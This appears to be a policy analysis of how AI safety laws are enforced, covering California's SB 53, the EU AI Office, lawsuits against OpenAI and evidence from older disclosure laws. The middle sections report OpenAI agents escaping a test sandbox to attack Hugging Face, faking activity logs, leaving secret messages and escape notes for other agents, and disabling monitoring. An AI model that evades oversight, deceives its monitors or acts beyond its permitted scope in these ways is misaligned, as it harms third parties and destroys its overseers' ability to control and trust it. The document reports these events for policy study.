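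Risto Uuk, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, called the requests "a necessary first step" but insufficient on their own. That seems fair, and expecting a fine within four months would be unreasonable. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares in July that the first three to six months of enforcement were likely to set the tone for years. Most of that period had passed by early December. Developers had learned that the Office asks questions promptly, but had not yet seen how it responds to an unsatisfactory answer or a missing incident report.

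The requests about training content may provide the first clear evidence that enforcement changes what companies do. In January 2026, researchers had found only four of the required summaries. If, for example, 30 companies received requests and 18 of them published a summary within six months, the requests would be the most likely explanation, because the Office chose companies that had neither published a summary nor joined its dialogues. If only two or three published one, the Commission would have to decide whether to start fining the others. Even widespread compliance would mainly help copyright holders, though, and would do little to make models safer.

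## What California's law and other state action have shown

California has been able to enforce SB 53 since 1 January 2026, seven months before the Commission could fine anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. By early December there was no public sign that the state had penalised a developer under the law, or that any developer had sent it an incident report. The attorney general sued OpenAI in November, but both claims relied on general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53's clearest effect so far came in February, when an outside group compared OpenAI's published promises with its conduct and accused it of breaking one.

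### The first alleged breach

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards designed to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards. If so, OpenAI broke a commitment that SB 53 legally required it to keep.

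OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't required. In the safety report it published with the model, it said they are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

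For OpenAI to have kept its promise, two things must be true. The safeguards must be required only for models that combine high cyber risk with autonomy, and this model must have lacked autonomy. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure autonomy, and it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If OpenAI had, say, a 70 per cent chance of being right on each point, and the two were independent, the chance that it kept its promise would be about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

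On OpenAI's reading, the promise depended on an ability that nobody can measure well, which led to the kind of technical argument that binding frameworks are supposed to spare the state.

The way OpenAI clarified the promise is also a problem for the law. SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework, so OpenAI could have added the autonomy condition openly before the release. If a company can instead clarify a promise in a document released with the model, the promise constrains it much less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company only has to pick its own safety plan, describe it honestly and either follow it or change it.

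The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The state may be investigating the February allegation privately, but no public finding, penalty or lawsuit over it seems to have followed. The November lawsuit accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own internal policies, but that claim concerns how it contained and monitored models during tests. After ten months, other developers are writing their own frameworks without knowing whether an ambiguous sentence is a good defence.

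### Anthropic's dropped pledge

That month, Anthropic took the more open course of rewriting its framework. It had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

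Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge is poor evidence for the theory that making promises binding leads companies to make weaker ones. The timing fits, since SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks, but Anthropic attributes the decision to competition, which would be a reason to drop the pledge with or without a law. California's maximum fine is also trivial compared with the cost of pausing.

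Another reason to doubt that the law was responsible is that SB 53 may enforce only the company's separate Frontier Compliance Framework. In that case, the pledge in the older policy may never have been binding under the law, and deleting it would have removed little legal risk.

Other companies retreated too. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause as their models approached certain red lines. All four face the same competition, and most or all of them face the same state law, so comparing them can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of the law. Internal legal advice could help separate them, as could evidence that companies deleted the promises a prosecutor could most easily prove they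 had broken and kept the vague ones.

Whatever the cause, SB 53 allowed the change. It requires a developer to explain how it handles catastrophic risk, but not to promise a pause. The EU's Code of Practice does better here because it requires signatories to hold back unacceptably risky models regardless of their own frameworks.

### What California counts as an incident

The Hugging Face intrusion in July tested SB 53's other main duty, which is to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the four kinds of incident that meet the definition, and the table compares the intrusion with each.

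| Kind of incident | Further condition | Did the intrusion qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or theft or modification of, a frontier model's parameters | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
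| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Happens outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

OpenAI's agents left a closed test and attacked another company, which most people would call a loss of control, but SB 53 counts it as one only if somebody is injured. Stealing the parameters of the world's most capable model would likewise not be a reportable incident unless somebody was physically harmed. The EU Code requires a report of such a theft within five days.

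The remaining part of the definition concerns deception. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written shortly after OpenAI disclosed its role, found each of that part's conditions uncertain and concluded that the law arguably didn't require a report.

The first is whether the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. In July, public accounts didn't say whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, so one could see them as simply using every available means to solve the task. The evidence of deception is now stronger. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the evaluation organisation METR found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks a lot like deceiving whoever monitors it.

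The second is whether the test was designed to elicit the behaviour. The statute excludes a test only if it aims to produce the deceptive behaviour itself, so KQED's statement that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running seems too broad. OpenAI designed the test to measure how well its models could hack a set target in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, it was not meant to find out whether the models would attack a real company. Their reading is therefore closer to the text.

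They consider the third condition the hardest to meet. The intrusion caused limited financial damage and no injuries, far short of 50 deaths. But the condition requires an incident to demonstrate a materially increased risk, not to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A company that published that description would struggle to maintain that its estimate of the danger hadn't changed.

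A report was therefore arguably due, and the case for one is stronger now than it was in July. If the 15 days ran from OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July, the deadline was 5 August. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR published its findings on the agents' behaviour about two weeks later, and Snow's office has given no public sign of reconsidering.

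OpenAI later disclosed what may be a stronger case. In early October, it reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If that happened during ordinary work, the exception for tests would not apply. It is not known whether OpenAI reported this to California.

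Arnold and Llerena mainly object that SB 53's definition limits required reports to cases where a model deceived someone and the event points to a larger danger. Officials often need a report to find out whether either is true. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours doesn't apply to incidents that fall outside it.

### What the state has received

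The public doesn't know how many incident reports, if any, the Office of Emergency Services has received. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A spokesperson for the Office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair account of the law's text, but it doesn't show whether anyone is complying.

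The public cannot see the reports, but the governor and members of the legislature may receive copies with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). The first public summary is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

The first summary may well be empty. That could mean that no model did anything dangerous, that developers ignored the law, or that the dangerous things they saw fell outside the definition. Only the last explanation has much support so far. Mission Local says SB 53 didn't cover the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models or the hijacked German wiki either.

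California says in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the company admitted losing control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself, that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that some were probably minor. Even so, an official who relied only on mandatory incident reports might not have heard of any of them.

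Developers' quarterly summaries of the risks from using their own models internally could fill part of this gap, since they cover models the public can't buy. But SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of those risks, according to the law firm Sidley's copy of the bill. Arnold and Llerena warn that duties of this kind give a company a reason to assess less, if it has to report only what its risk assessments find and no rule sets how thorough they must be. They also find it odd that some state laws restrict officials from passing these summaries on, when the federal government may be the only body able to act on a threat to national security.

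### Which employees can speak up

A state that receives few reports has to learn about problems from people inside the companies. When the bill passed, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* said California would need whistleblowers to find out whether developers were complying. SB 53 bans developers from silencing or punishing whistleblowers, but the ban protects only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing risk. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) says late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

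SB 53 may not protect an employee who reports a danger to the state if her job doesn't include managing catastrophic risk. Before the summer's attack on Hugging Face, according to press reports, an agent had left notes in part of OpenAI's infrastructure explaining how other agents could escape the company's constraints. An engineer who maintains servers could easily be the first person to find such a note, and her job may not include managing catastrophic risk. The EU's whistleblower tool is open to anyone who works with a provider, whatever their role.

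The attorneys general of fifteen other states raised the same concern in August. In a letter to Altman published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they demanded that OpenAI ensure nobody suffered for protected whistleblowing or for reporting unlawful or harmful activity. The demand covered all OpenAI personnel, not just risk staff, but the letter doesn't give employees a new right to sue.

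### Enforcement without a transparency law

The attorneys general sent that letter on 3 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role. They came from Iowa, Texas, Florida, Pennsylvania and 11 other states. None of these is among the three states with a transparency law for frontier developers. They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including any material on earlier intrusions and staff concerns about safeguards. They also asked it to stop testing its models' ability to carry out complex attacks until it could show it had the tests under control.

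The letter relied on consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and its facts came from news reports, Hugging Face's technical account and OpenAI's blog post. Public disclosure did prompt officials to act, as its supporters expect, but no transparency law had required that disclosure. There is no evidence that the letter led OpenAI to pause some of its work that month.

Alabama followed with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, which the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced on 24 August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served his own subpoena at the end of the month. His department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

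On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant oversight, when it had missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping. The state also argues that the testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

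The caption does not cite SB 53, even though that law prohibits a developer from breaking its own safety policy when the policy is part of a published framework. The state could still invoke SB 53, since the unfair competition law covers "unlawful" practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. But Bonta evidently thought he had a workable case under general law alone.

The remedies may partly explain his choice. He is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so a defendant would have to commit 400 violations to owe as much as the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. He also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to secure its test environments would reduce risk directly, and the profits could be much larger than any fine under SB 53.

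OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the lawsuit's claims.

The two sides disagree sharply about how much OpenAI has told the state. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Even if that's true, the subpoenas seem to have achieved more than the reporting duty did. The figure of 80 came out during the investigation, and the lawsuit made it public. Only ten days earlier, the AI Office had asked OpenAI how many incidents there had been, and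 any answer it receives will normally stay confidential.

Published promises matter in this case too, because a company can't mislead people about its safeguards if it says nothing about them. The case supports the view that disclosure gives courts statements to examine, though it may also make OpenAI's lawyers more cautious.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, is also investigating AI developers. A senior official confirmed on 30 September that it was looking into possible dangers to consumers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* describes this investigation as the first official American enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents. Because the FTC is questioning several laboratories at once, it can find out whether they share a weakness, which is an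 advantage over the states' inquiries into OpenAI. The FTC had announced no findings by early December.

### Laws for auditors

Officials in several states now want someone other than the developer to examine the evidence. Of the three state transparency laws, only Illinois' SB 315 requires third-party evaluation. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that could make such checks easier in California. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems and models comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

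CBS describes laws that organise auditing but mentions no requirement for frontier developers to commission audits. The laws could still ease the shortage of established auditors, because a register with common standards should help new firms win trust. Some of those firms' customers may then come from Illinois.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how a company can limit an audit by setting its terms. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine what its agents had done, and they produced valuable findings about the agents but very little about the company. Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular behaviour in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the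 failure.

A mandatory audit could cover both if the law let the auditor choose the period and the questions. An audit might also have helped with GPT-5.3-Codex. If an auditor had been required to confirm before release that OpenAI was following its framework, the auditor would have needed to ask whether a "high" cyber rating triggered the safeguards. OpenAI would then have had to settle the wording before anyone used the model.

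Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required audits and a kill switch. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. That is plausible, but he was running for Congress on his record, and nobody knows whether an auditor would have found the flaw the agents exploited. Newsom has since signed an executive order calling for research into a kill switch for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

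### Choices California still has to make

Some of SB 53's problems come from its text and others from how the state applies it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to guide the state in applying the law. They name three early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort the information they receive about incidents.

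The year's events bear directly on the last two. A more detailed framework would have made clear whether the safeguards for a "high" cyber rating also depended on autonomy. If the state expected that level of detail, it could ask for a clearer text before a release instead of arguing about the wording afterwards. On sorting incidents, Snow's answer at the hearing suggests that officials began by asking whether the event met the statutory threshold. They could also have asked what it revealed about future incidents, but they have little information to go on. Arnold and Llerena say current laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary. An official couldn't learn from that how hard the test environment was to escape from, how long the developer took to notice, or whether it had seen earlier warnings.

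Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to refine the definition of an incident as they learn, and to investigate serious incidents. They would widen the duty to report but make reporting easier. A company in an emergency could send a simple notice and explain later, and it could describe less urgent cases in periodic reports. This seems sensible, because a strict deadline would require 80 rushed filings for the 80 losses of control, whereas a single quarterly table could cover them all and might reveal a pattern.

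The state will also need people to read what it receives. Bonta said in February that he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues add that California must prepare for the possibility of AI taking over AI research. Companies might then keep their most important models in-house for months before any customer saw them, and a law focused on releases would miss much of the danger.

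OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it too asked California for a stronger law. It wants the state to require monitoring for serious incidents while developers train and test their models, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company and thinks such rules could protect established firms by raising costs for new ones. This would be a more serious concern if the rules covered start-ups, but the legislature could keep SB 53's revenue threshold while adding the duties OpenAI has proposed.

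## What disclosure laws in other fields achieved

No study has yet measured whether an AI disclosure law reduced harm, so the best evidence comes from older laws in other fields. Economists have checked some of these laws against counts of injuries or hospital admissions. One law, on mine safety, seems to have prevented injuries. A salmonella outbreak may explain the apparent success of restaurant grading in Los Angeles, the most famous example. Publishing the results of heart surgery appears to have harmed some of the sickest patients.

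The 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, proposed an influential theory of why the results differ so much. In this theory, disclosure reduces a risk only if the people who receive the information can act on it and companies respond by making their products or workplaces safer. The book examined 18 disclosure policies and, according to Shen and colleagues, found that many were ineffective or even counterproductive. Graham's essay *Disclosure Dilemmas* later applied the same thinking to AI.

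Safety ratings on new cars show how disclosure is supposed to reduce risk. A buyer compares two cars and chooses the safer one, and the other manufacturer improves its brakes to win customers back. Safety doesn't improve if the buyer can afford only one of the cars, or if the manufacturer spends its money on advertising instead.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades, which they displayed to customers. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20 per cent and that inspection scores had risen by about 5 per cent. They also found that hygiene scores had not affected revenue before the grades were introduced, but that an A then raised it by about 5 per cent. It seems that customers acted on the grades and restaurants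 responded.

The raw figures for 1998 looked convincing, with admissions for food-related digestive illness falling by 13.3 per cent in Los Angeles and rising by 3.2 per cent in the rest of California. The study also looked at digestive disorders unrelated to food, in case people in Los Angeles had simply started going to hospital less often.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from Seattle to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the fall in illness in 61 per cent of the debates it identified about adopting grades. *Full Disclosure* treated restaurant grading as its model case and relied only on the evidence from Los Angeles.

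Ho and his co-authors had believed the finding too. But while designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades for Seattle, they calculated that even a 20 per cent fall in illness would be hard to detect. To find out why a fall had been so visible in Los Angeles, they collected hospital records going back to 1983 and the illness reports that doctors and laboratories must send to health departments.

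The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state a few years before the grades. The main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch. Egg producers adopted stricter safety practices, and cases fell across the region. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, did not grade its restaurants at all, but its salmonella rate followed almost the same path:

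| Year | Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

As a placebo test, Ho and colleagues then applied the original statistical model to the other counties of Southern California as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, which none of them had. They found an effect about as large as the one in Los Angeles, so the model was evidently detecting something other than grading.

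The calculation behind these results is a chain of subtractions:

effect of grades = (change in food-borne admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

Food-borne admissions fell by 0.19 on a logarithmic scale, or about 17 per cent, in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California. Other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 in the rest of the region. The estimated effect is therefore close to zero. The original model gives a fall of 0.28 on the same data because it assumes that food-borne and other digestive admissions followed the same trend in the comparison counties, when they moved in opposite directions.

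In their reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their finding of a fall relative to the rest of California. However, they reported that the fall was pronounced only when compared with the centre and north of the state, and was statistically insignificant when compared with the rest of the south. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too.

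The outbreak is a better explanation, though the policy may have affected neighbouring counties. Salmonella fell by 41 per cent in Orange County in 1998 and by 20 per cent in Los Angeles, and a policy is unlikely to work twice as well in a neighbouring county as in the one that adopted it. Ho and colleagues also found no statistically significant effects on neighbouring counties.

These findings don't rule out a health benefit from grades. Ho and colleagues concede that better research designs could miss even a substantial effect, because a small number of outbreaks cause most hospital admissions. They also didn't re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. So there is still evidence that grades changed what customers and restaurants did, but little credible evidence that fewer people became ill as a result.

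Later work supports the idea that diners respond when the information reaches them at the right moment. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in San Francisco that put hygiene scores on the review site Yelp. Posting the scores cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to the others. A prominent alert about poor hygiene cut them by a further 9 per cent, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second.

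Disclosure can also make inspectors less reliable. The Transparency Policy Project notes evidence of inspectors becoming more lenient over time, of grade inflation in San Diego and of inconsistent scoring in New York. If a B drives customers away from a restaurant, an inspector may find it easier to award an A than to argue over the grade.

### Mine safety in financial reports

The strongest evidence that disclosure can prevent injuries comes from American mines. After a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people in April 2010, Congress required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, to list their safety violations in their financial reports. If inspectors find an imminent danger at a mine, a domestic owner must also announce it to investors within four business days.

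This law revealed almost nothing new, because the government's mine-safety agency already published violations on its website, usually within 24 hours of an inspection. But the site had few visitors, and adding up the record of a company with many mines took some work. Any effect of the law must therefore have come from putting the same facts where more people would see them.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared the mines of 151 registered companies with mines whose owners were not registered and so did not have to report. After the law took effect, citations for safety violations fell by about 11 per cent at the registered companies' mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13 per cent. The safer mines were also less productive, and the extra labour cost was about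 0.9 per cent of revenue.

Several details make the result more believable. The researchers counted citations per hour of inspection, so shorter visits can't explain the fall. They also checked whether inspectors had begun to protect companies by writing up serious violations as minor ones, which didn't have to go into the reports, but minor citations did not increase. Injuries fell too, which matters because fewer citations don't necessarily mean a safer mine.

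The main threat to this conclusion is that public anger over the disaster might have pushed large, well-known companies to improve safety even without a reporting requirement. But the two groups of mines had followed similar trends from 2000 until the law, and they had reacted in the same way to a 2006 safety law that was passed after similar accidents and applied to all mines. These tests can't rule out every other cause, but the Los Angeles study failed tests of this kind. The journal version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017), again found fewer citations, fewer injuries and lower productivity.

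Investors seem to have provided the pressure. When a company announced an imminent danger, its share price fell by an average of 0.41 per cent. Mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that said they preferred socially responsible investment. Both reactions were weaker when the same kind of violation appeared only on the agency's website.

The mine law therefore helped miners without requiring them to read the reports. Investors read them, and managers apparently cared enough about investors to spend money on safety. But the law built on a strong system of verification. Federal inspectors must visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, and companies reported the inspectors' findings rather than their own.

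### Pollution figures that companies estimate

The Toxics Release Inventory, run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), is a public catalogue of the dangerous chemicals that industrial plants say they release. Companies reported 3.35 billion pounds of releases in 2023, slightly more than in the previous two years but less than a decade earlier (Borst 2025, *EPA*). This long-run fall may not show that disclosure worked, because the companies supply the figures themselves.

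But reported emissions can fall without the air getting cleaner. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared companies' reports with readings from EPA pollution monitors and found that the large drops in reported emissions did not always come with similar drops in the monitor readings.

They also looked for signs of inaccurate numbers using Benford's law, a regularity in the first digits of many natural sets of figures. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is:

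share = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

About 30 per cent of the numbers should therefore begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with a 9. People who invent or guess figures tend to miss this pattern. The monitor readings for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, had the expected sort of pattern but the companies' reports did not, which suggests that plants were misreporting both chemicals. The test can't show whether they did so deliberately.

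More recent measurements also suggest that companies underestimate their pollution. In 2023 the EPA made 20 industrial plants install temporary monitors around their perimeters. ProPublica's *The EPA Let Companies Estimate Their Own Pollution Levels* compared the readings with the levels the EPA had predicted from the companies' own estimates. The measured level was higher in 36 of 37 comparisons. At a Dow plant in Louisiana, the level of vinyl chloride, which causes cancer, was 156 times the prediction.

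Companies may report inaccurate emissions without lying. A large plant has thousands of valves and joints that can leak, so the EPA lets companies estimate their leaks by multiplying the amount of equipment or activity by a standard leakage figure, and some of these figures are poor. Cary Secrest, a former EPA inspector, told ProPublica that he doesn't think companies deliberately underestimate their emissions, but he thinks accurate figures are impossible without measurement.

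Part of the gap may also come from the EPA's software, which converts emissions into concentrations in the surrounding air. *Ambient Measurements of Hazardous Air Pollutants in the United States* (Padilla, Peters and colleagues, 2024) compared measured and modelled levels of 79 pollutants at 489 sites. The measured level was higher in 74 per cent of comparisons, typically by a factor of two. This gap is much smaller than the one at the worst plants, so the software alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 156.

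Self-reported figures can also overstate a risk. A ProPublica reporter who went to investigate an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland found that it wasn't real. Errors like this waste the time of people who try to act on a disclosure and make them less likely to trust the next one.

Better measurement can make companies' reports more accurate even if audits are rare. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that companies' lead figures became significantly more accurate after a new EPA rule in 2001. This surprised them, because the chance of an audit and the expected penalty for misreporting had apparently both fallen. They suggest that companies had invested in meeting the rule's specific requirements, and that the public had become more aware of the dangers of lead.

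The clearest fall in pollution followed a rule that went beyond disclosure. About a decade ago, the EPA required oil refineries to monitor benzene around their perimeters and cut emissions if the level exceeded a set limit. One refinery in New Mexico had more than 100 times the predicted level. Benzene near refineries then began to fall sharply, and by 2022 the New Mexico refinery was within the limit. Because the rule required refineries to fix leaks as well as measure benzene, nobody can say how much measurement alone contributed.

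Rules like these are vulnerable to being weakened because they reveal problems that are expensive to fix. In 2024 the EPA ordered more than 130 other plants to install permanent monitors. The Trump administration announced in 2025 that it would reconsider the rules, and it gave about 50 chemical plants two-year exemptions. Government monitors can't replace the plants' own monitors everywhere. The news outlet Floodlight examined 100 large polluters in four states and found that, for 71 of them, no government monitor in the state could detect the chemical they released most.

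### Surgeons' report cards

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on coronary bypass surgery, an operation that restores blood flow to the heart. The report cards were meant to help patients choose the best hospitals and surgeons, which would force the others to improve. They covered patient outcomes, which most people would want a disclosure law to measure.

But a surgeon can improve those figures by choosing healthier patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients who each have a 2 per cent risk of dying and ten very ill patients who each have a 20 per cent risk. On average, 3.8 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon turns away the ten sickest, the published death rate falls from 3.8 to 2 per cent. But if those ten each have a 40 per cent risk of dying without the operation, expected deaths among all 100 rise from 3.8 to 5.8. A report card can adjust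 for how ill the patients were, but surgeons will often know things about a patient that the adjustment leaves out.

In *Is more information better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied records from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. They found that after the report cards were published, hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and instead gave them less effective treatments that the report cards didn't cover.

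The report cards did some good. NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, a summary of the research, notes that a larger share of sicker heart patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for complex cases. But Dranove and colleagues found that, on balance, the report cards led to more spending on care and worse health, particularly for sicker patients. They concluded that the policy reduced patients' welfare, at least in the short run. Surgeons and hospitals might do better once the measures improve, but the early harm is a serious warning about publishing a number that people can improve by avoiding hard cases.

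### What separates success from failure

| Law | Basis of the information | Who could act on it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Inspections by county officials | Diners | Higher inspection scores; effect on illness disputed |
| Mine safety in financial reports | Inspections by federal officials | Investors | Fewer citations and injuries, lower productivity |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Companies' own reports | Anyone who looked it up | Reported emissions fell more than some measured levels |
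| Monitors at refineries | Measurements at the perimeter | Regulators, with a legal limit | Less benzene |
| Surgeons' report cards | Patients' outcomes | Patients and their doctors | Better matching, but worse health overall |

Five cases are too few to prove a general rule, and researchers chose them partly because the data existed. Ho and colleagues mention other studies that found weaker effects. Report cards on nursing homes made patients only slightly more likely to choose better ones, and grades for schools affected house prices only temporarily. Disclosure laws seem to have small effects more often than large ones.

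The mine law and the report cards both put pressure on the people they covered, but they had opposite results because those people could respond in different ways. The easiest way for a mine owner to receive fewer citations was apparently to obey the safety rules, whereas a surgeon could get a better score by refusing a patient. A good disclosure law therefore has to make real improvement easier than any way of getting the same score without improving.

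It also matters who does the measuring. A chemical plant could report smaller leaks by using a more generous estimate, but mine owners couldn't lower their reported violations this way because they didn't record the violations themselves. Independent inspectors can become lenient, as in restaurant inspections, but their measurements give outsiders something to compare with a company's account.

The mine law extends the theory in *Full Disclosure* because the readers whose response mattered were neither customers nor victims. This is encouraging for AI because the people at risk from a dangerous model may never have used it.

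### How advanced AI compares

Most people wouldn't read an AI safety report, and an ordinary user who did couldn't do much with it. A diner who sees a C hygiene grade on a restaurant's door can reduce their risk by eating elsewhere. But switching chatbots because one developer has poor safeguards against biological weapons doesn't make a user safer, since a terrorist can still use the first chatbot.

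Investors could make better use of disclosures. If a trillion-dollar AI company's shares fell by 0.41 per cent, as the mine owners' did, it would lose $4.1 billion in market value, thousands of times California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation. But nobody has shown that AI investors would react this way, and a developer without publicly traded shares has no daily share price to fall. Investors in a fast-growing company might also read an alarming test result as evidence of an impressive model.

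Investors would first need to see the information. The mine law put safety records in companies' financial reports, whereas the EU's reports go confidentially to the AI Office. Full publication would create security problems, but lawmakers could follow the mine law's example and require developers to tell investors, in a standard form, how many serious incidents they had reported and whether a regulator had found a violation. An annual report could disclose, for example, that a model escaped from a test without explaining how.

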